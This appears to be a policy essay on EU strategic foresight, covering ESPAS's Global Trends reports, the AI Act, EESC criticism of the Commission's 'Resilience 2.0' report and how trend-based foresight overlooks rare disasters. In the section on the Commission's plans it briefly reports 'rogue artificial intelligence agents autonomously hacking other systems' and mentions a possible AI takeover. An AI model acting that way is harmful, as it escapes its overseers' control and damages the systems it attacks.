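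Foresight could have helped earlier, through a scenario exercise between 2019 and 2021 on how a law based on intended purpose would apply to a system that had none. The Commission's handbook now recommends this kind of exercise, which does not require a forecast of when such systems will arrive. A report that mentioned superintelligence was a reasonable prompt for one. The gap in the proposal suggests that nobody ran the exercise, or that the drafters did not hear about the result.

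### AI in the Commission's recent plans

The European Commission's *2025 Strategic Foresight Report*, published in September 2025, describes AI as a "force multiplier" that can give people capabilities once reserved for governments or experts, including advanced bioweapons and cyber capabilities. It calls for urgent reflection on scenarios, "including the extremes", and for decisive policy action. It also identifies the market power of a few global companies and deepfakes in elections as concerns, and acknowledges that the EU's own model can hinder innovation. The passage emphasises misuse and does not explicitly mention AI escaping human control, though "the extremes" may be meant to include it.

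The European Commission cites an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the point about force multiplication, and CFG for the effect on jobs. It uses ESPAS's 2024 report for population, migration and regional disparities, but not in its main passage on AI. However, ESPAS's horizon scanning (a regular search for early signs of change) supplied the boxes on emerging issues in the Commission's report. One box describes a scenario in which AI systems use data from people's nervous systems to steer their political behaviour. This is a documented use of ESPAS's work on AI, but in another foresight report rather than in a decision.

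Ten weeks later the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules, but it left in place the duties for the most powerful models, which are the rules that bear on bioweapons and cyberattacks. The proposal therefore contradicts the Commission's call for decisive action less directly than it seems to.

The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), adopted on 4 November 2026, opens with a list of recent shocks that "we have witnessed". Alongside Russian attacks, energy prices, drought and wildfires, it includes "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" (agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). The Commission credits no foresight work in the introduction, and the rogue agents are evidently on the list because of incidents. According to ESPAS (2026), the Commission co-hosted the network's conference on European security the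 day before adoption, too late to affect the text.

ESPAS did name the danger two and a half years earlier, in 2024. If that warning had changed the Commission's thinking, there should have been some sign of it before the incidents. But von der Leyen's political guidelines, presented three months after the warning, treated AI mainly as an industrial opportunity, with plans for shared computing facilities and faster adoption by companies.

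The new programme still gives more attention to developing AI than to its risks. In the chapter on competitiveness, the European Commission promises a plan for industrial AI in five sectors, including health, defence and space, and more funding for chips, data and computing power. The chapter does not mention rogue agents, and its most closely related passage is one sentence on strengthening Europe's cyber preparedness.

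### The case for a weaker influence

ESPAS may still have made the AI Act a little easier to agree on, most likely during the seven months between von der Leyen's promise and the White Paper. In October 2019 ESPAS devoted its two-day annual conference to the themes of Gaub's report, including technology. EU Monitor's *ESPAS Annual Conference 2019, Brussels* (2019) lists Commissioners Cecilia Malmström and Maroš Šefčovič in connection with the event, and Šefčovič took charge of foresight that December. Officials who had worked on the report or attended the conference would have found much of the White Paper familiar, including the idea that Europe can offer ethical standards when it trails in research and investment.

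This familiarity matters because several institutions have to agree. Officials who already accept that AI is a matter for EU policy can move straight to arguing about the rules. A report prepared with staff from the Commission, Parliament and the Council secretariat also helps anyone defending an AI law in an internal meeting, because colleagues cannot dismiss it as one institution's preoccupation.

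The report could plausibly have influenced the Act, but nobody involved seems to have said publicly that it did. The people who negotiated the Act were mostly members of Parliament, national diplomats and the Commission's digital department, not the foresight officials who meet through ESPAS. At most, the report supported a course the Commission had already chosen.

This kind of support can also do harm, because a network that draws on the Commission's own papers is likely to repeat the Commission's oversights. Apart from the half-sentence on superintelligence, Gaub described AI largely as a set of tools for particular tasks. The Commission made the same assumption in its 2021 proposal, and the Council and Parliament spent much of the next two years correcting it.

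## Consensus drafting and rare catastrophes in EU foresight

Since the 2019 Global Trends report, the EU has been badly prepared for three crises: a pandemic, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and, in 2025, a rupture with the United States over trade and security. Before that rupture, the German foreign-policy think tank DGAP (2023) had faulted analysts as well as politicians for failing to see such crises coming.

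"Failing to see it coming" can mean that analysts never thought of an event, or that they judged it too unlikely to dwell on. It can also mean that governments had a clear warning and did little about it. Better foresight helps when analysts overlook or underrate a danger, but much less when governments ignore a warning.

### Did ESPAS miss the shocks of 2020 to 2025?

Gaub lists seven megatrends and seven catalysts in the 2019 report, and none of the fourteen headings concerns disease. Réchard noted that the coronavirus pandemic broke out less than a year later. *The Global Future* (2021), a mid-term update from ESPAS, referred to "unexpected developments on several fronts".

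The possibility of a pandemic was well known, though its timing was unexpected. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned of a fast-spreading respiratory disease. A 2013 EU law let member states buy medical supplies jointly, but the EU did not create a common medical stockpile until March 2020. The EU therefore knew about the danger and did too little, and its foresight network did not make pandemics a headline trend.

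Noonan and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that expertise on geopolitical conflict and financial weakness had grown before 2020, but that the crisis came from the health sector. They gave health its own chapter, which is sensible but mainly responds to the last crisis.

ESPAS had identified war as a concern in 2019, when Gaub devoted a chapter to changing warfare. Russia had annexed Crimea five years earlier. In the winter of 2021–22, US officials publicly warned of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, but several European governments doubted them. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to be evacuated.

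The EU's dependence on Russian gas is a clearer case of a warning that led to too little action, and the warning came from the kind of exercise that critics of EU foresight now ask for. In 2014 the Commission ran stress tests that simulated a six-month halt in Russian supplies. Some useful investment followed, for example in pipelines that could carry gas in both directions, but Russia's share of EU gas imports rose from 39% in 2013 to about 45% in 2021.

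The summary of the 2024 report mentions the United States only as China's rival. One of its questions is how the EU can act "with partners where possible and autonomously where necessary", which allows for an unreliable ally without naming one. A break with the United States was already plausible by then. Two months before the report came out, Donald Trump, who was running for president again, told a rally that he had threatened to encourage Russia to do whatever it wanted to NATO allies that spent too little on defence.

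Borges de Castro and Schmertzing write that "plausible events and crises" caught Europe unprepared in 2025, including Trump's re-election, Russian intimidation and a shortage of chips from Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in the Netherlands. After the Dutch government took control of the firm, China blocked exports of its chips and European carmakers ran short. In the 2024 report, Noonan and colleagues had described the general danger of states using economic ties as weapons, though nobody could expect a trends report to predict a dispute over one company.

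Judging by this record, EU bodies mostly underestimated known dangers or failed to prepare for them, so a more imaginative Global Trends report would have helped only partly.

### Does consensus make foresight cautious?

Consensus drafting is one possible explanation for caution. If nine institutions have to accept a text, each can object to whatever embarrasses it, and the report may end up offending nobody. For instance, naming the United States as a possible threat in an election year would have been awkward for the EU's diplomats.

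There is little direct evidence for this. In 2024 a final drafting team of six, including an editor, worked with ten other colleagues from the member bodies, and together they chose the ten topics. The 2019 report had one lead author and followed a year of consultation and review. Neither account of the process shows who objected to what or whether anyone cut a passage, so the charge is an inference from the finished reports.

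If the inference is right, a report with one lead author should be bolder than one written by a team. The 2019 report, which Gaub led, is slightly bolder than the team's 2024 report. Gaub raised the possibility of superintelligence by 2030 and named human extinction as the worst outcome of warming beyond 1.5 degrees. Gaub cited no source for the extinction claim, and mainstream climate science does not expect extinction at anything like that level of warming. But two reports are a very small sample, and the 2024 team also included a sentence about AI taking over.

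ESPAS also has a way to reduce the pressure to compromise. The 2024 report carries a disclaimer that it does not bind the nine bodies, and a statement in its foreword that it does not represent their views. An institution can let an awkward sentence stand if nobody will treat it as official policy. Some officials told Oger that ESPAS meetings offer a similar freedom.

Borges de Castro and Schmertzing criticise foresight that avoids politically charged topics, but they call this a problem in other parts of the world too and do not single out ESPAS. They want ESPAS to grow into an international hub. They point out that the United States has been shutting down its Global Trends report and that Singapore has not held its well-known symposium on risk since 2019.

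Comparing Gaub's report with work by a single member of the network supports the charge better. After the pandemic began, the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) published three scenarios for the world. In one, two camps of countries have very little contact with each other, and in another, Europe gives up its global role and turns inwards. None of the three is obviously the best. Gaub's report, by contrast, has one scenario in which Europe acts and one in which it does not, so readers can hardly disagree about which to prefer.

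The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation outside the EU institutions, has gone further in one of its scenarios for 2035, in which the United States withdraws from Europe, Russia becomes dominant and the EU breaks apart into competing blocs. Nine EU bodies seem unlikely to endorse such a scenario jointly, even with a disclaimer.

Agreement is still useful, especially on facts. The European Commission's 2025 Strategic Foresight Report uses a projection from ESPAS that the EU will have 17 million fewer people of working age in 2040 than in 2023. Institutions can negotiate over pensions or migration more easily if they have already accepted the same figure. Agreement is less useful on questions such as whether the EU might break apart, and a network could agree on the figures while publishing scenarios that no member endorses.

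### The criticism of "Resilience 2.0"

The best-documented complaint that EU foresight is timid concerns the Commission. Its 2025 report, subtitled "Resilience 2.0", urges the EU to change before crises hit instead of reacting to each one. It surveys global megatrends, describes a resilient EU in 2040 and proposes eight areas for action. The Commission says many different futures are plausible, including some that recently seemed unthinkable, but develops none of them into a scenario. Several of the actions were already Commission policy, such as AI "gigafactories" and a Savings and Investments Union to channel Europeans' savings into companies.

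The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an ESPAS member that advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, adopted an opinion on the report in March 2026 by 184 votes to none, with three abstentions. The EESC welcomed the report but found it "too close to existing political trajectories". Its main reason is that megatrends extend long-running developments into the future, so analysts who rely on them can miss abrupt changes.

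The EESC wanted the Commission to write an optimistic, a pessimistic and a highly disruptive scenario and test its proposals against them. The aim of "technology sovereignty", for example, might look different in a world of "tech titans", companies powerful enough to challenge governments. The EESC also asked the Commission to explain its reasoning, including which assumptions it had challenged and how. This is a fair request, because the Commission wants policies that hold up in divergent futures but had not described those futures.

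The EESC's opinion is itself a fairly good example of consensus drafting. The EESC calls for common EU-wide resilience measures but warns against making them too stringent. It also wants foresight on family businesses, small island states, capital markets and labour migration. Each topic may deserve attention, but covering them all would lengthen the next report without making it bolder.

Not every expert the EESC consulted wanted foresight to focus more on disruption. At a hearing in January 2026, according to the EESC's summary, Alice Ekman, research director at the EUISS, warned against "attractive but groundless disruption narratives". Ekman preferred to start from close analysis of the present and prioritise the most likely developments, such as continued rapprochement between China and Russia. Rafał Kierzenkowski of the OECD presented foresight as disciplined preparation for disruptive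 futures.

Ekman's warning is useful, since anyone can invent a frightening story and a bad scenario wastes officials' time. The OECD's method partly addresses this problem by requiring analysts to list their assumptions before they imagine any scenarios. But a foresight unit that prioritises the most likely developments will tend to overlook unlikely disasters, however good its analysis is.

The European Commission replied in a document also headed *Strategic Foresight Report 2025* (2026). It presented the 2025 edition as the framework for a new generation of reports, which would explore alternative scenarios from 2026. This is a real concession, but the Commission had already promised it in the 2025 report, which it called "transitional". The reply did not directly answer the charge of staying close to current policy or explain how the Commission would stress-test its proposals. The Commission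 "takes note" of six of the eleven recommendations, including those on innovation gaps and migration.

The EESC had also asked for a joint exercise to give all the institutions a common long-term vision. The Commission answered that ESPAS already provides for this, because its five-yearly report makes it possible to propose such a vision before each political cycle. Yet the 2024 report offers no policy prescriptions and does not represent the members' views, so it is hard to see how it could be their common vision. The request is also in tension with the EESC's wish for more disruptive foresight, since the institutions are unlikely to all endorse a vision that dwells on their failures.

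An older criticism concerns the Commission's use of backcasting, or working back from a desired future. *Foresight is a messy methodology but a marvellous mindset* (2023), a commentary by a researcher at the Brussels think tank CEPS, discusses the Commission's 2022 report on the green and digital transitions. It describes backcasting as useful for planning but "single-mindedly deterministic", because the method leaves out the futures in which the plan goes wrong. It proposes imagining ways the Green Deal could fail and preparing for them. The researcher, who had originally meant to call the commentary "Foresight is a scam that everyone should do", also complained that workshop results can depend on which expert is talkative.

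The criticism only partly applies to ESPAS. Oger found that the network moved towards backcasting after 2019, but the 2024 Global Trends report surveys trends rather than working back from a desired Europe. Its weakness is closer to the one the EESC identified, since it too is organised around trends already under way.

### Why likely trends leave out rare disasters

Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in any year, independently of other years. The chance that it happens at least once in the 16 years from 2024 to 2040 is about 15% (1 − 0.99¹⁶). Since it probably won't happen in that time, authors who describe the most likely course of events can reasonably leave it out.

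If there were ten unrelated disasters with the same odds, the same authors would leave out all ten because each is unlikely, yet the chance that at least one strikes by 2040 would be about 80%. A report can be right that each disaster is unlikely and still leave its readers unprepared for the probable case in which at least one happens. Political incentives make this worse. The chance of any particular disaster over a five-year term is only about 5%, so a Commission President who ignores it will probably get away with it.

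The design of the 2019 report makes such omissions likely, because an improbable disaster fits none of its three categories well. Gaub starts with megatrends, described as "irreversible certainties", then adds the less certain catalysts, and then turns to the decisions that Europeans can still take.

Gaub also avoided dwelling on catastrophe because, as Gaub argued in the report, terrifying forecasts often make people freeze, and the purpose of foresight is to make them act. Gaub's evidence is that pictures of dying cancer patients have not stopped people from smoking. But an official who reads about pandemics can respond with ordinary work, such as ordering vaccines or drawing up a plan, while a smoker has to give up a habit. The argument supports pairing each danger with something to do about it rather than leaving dangers out.

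The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Commission's call for evidence*, written for the 2025 report, warned that the Atlantic currents that keep northern and western Europe mild could shut down within a few decades. It called for a climate security strategy that accounts for such tipping points, and for better preparation against biological threats. It also objected that the EU has no planning beyond 2050 and no mechanism for representing future generations. ESPAS currently looks ahead only to 2040.

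In its *Call for evidence for the EU’s Strategic Foresight Report 2026*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) put more weight on what the EU could build. It proposed developing protective technologies, such as broad-spectrum drugs and systems that detect new pathogens, before dangerous technologies mature. It also wanted factories that can increase production quickly in a crisis, and infrastructure decisions that later generations can reverse. A data centre with a 30-year lease and a fossil-fuelled power supply, for example, could become a liability.

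These proposals partly avoid Ekman's objection, because a system for detecting pathogens is useful whichever pathogen appears, so officials do not need a convincing story about a particular outbreak. However, much of the 2026 submission is about one of CFG's own favourite subjects, solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight back to space), on which it runs a programme. Neither submission criticises ESPAS.

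Some of these dangers do appear in the Commission's 2025 report. It mentions the disruption of Atlantic currents in one sentence about tipping points. A box on solar geoengineering, drawn from ESPAS's horizon scanning, notes that several countries could test the technology while no international framework governs it. Another box describes alliances of states and companies that could control a raw material much as OPEC has tried to control oil. But the report gives no probabilities for any of these and does not work through the consequences of a disaster.

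### Horizon scanning and preparedness

Horizon scanning could be ESPAS's best answer to the criticism that it relies on established trends. Scanners collect early signs and compare them to see which might matter together. At the EESC's hearing, a UN Development Programme adviser described a network of about 700 scanners who meet regularly to do this. ESPAS works for a narrower audience and has published three horizon-scanning issues in the past 13 months. Their headline topics include "biobots" (robots made with living tissue) in November 2025, "eroding security (infra)structures" in March 2026 and "strategic institutional ignorance" in September 2026.

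These topics are far from the Commission's priorities. But horizon scanners look for novelty, and many of the worst dangers are old. Pandemics and wars between great powers have happened before, and the risk of one can grow for years without producing a sign that looks new. Horizon scanning is therefore better suited to detecting surprises from technology or social change than the return of a familiar disaster.

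Two of ESPAS's founding institutions, the Commission and Parliament, deal with risks more directly in other work. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published the study *Risks on the horizon*, and Parliament's research service has published the series *Future Shocks*.

The largest effort is the Preparedness Union Strategy, which the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief presented in March 2025. It encourages households to keep 72 hours of supplies and promises an EU-wide assessment of risks and threats. According to the Commission's 2025 foresight report, the strategy also calls for scanning beyond immediate threats, including "hard-to-imagine" longer-term scenarios. The strategy is the strongest reply to the claim that the EU neglects rare disasters, because it is meant to lead to stockpiles and plans. ESPAS can take little credit for it, since it followed a report by Sauli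 Niinistö, the former Finnish President, whom von der Leyen had asked for advice in March 2024, a month before the latest Global Trends report came out.

The EESC still saw a gap between long-term foresight and preparedness. It asked the Commission to connect foresight with the funding cycles of the preparedness strategy, so that money does not simply follow the latest crisis. This matters because dependence on Russian gas grew even though the Commission had a scenario and results from the 2014 gas tests.

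The 2026 Strategic Foresight Report, on the future of the EU in a changing world, was to be the first with alternative scenarios. Europalov's *Strategisk fremsynsrapport 2026 for EUs politikkutvikling*, an entry in a Norwegian database of EU legislation, records that the Commission announced the report on 11 December 2025 and took comments until 22 January. All the earlier editions had appeared by September of their year, but no published version of this one had been found by early December 2026. A scenario in which one of the Commission's own priorities fails would answer much of the EESC's criticism. Addressing CFG's concerns would also require a scenario for an unlikely disaster, with a budget and a named department responsible for preparing for it.
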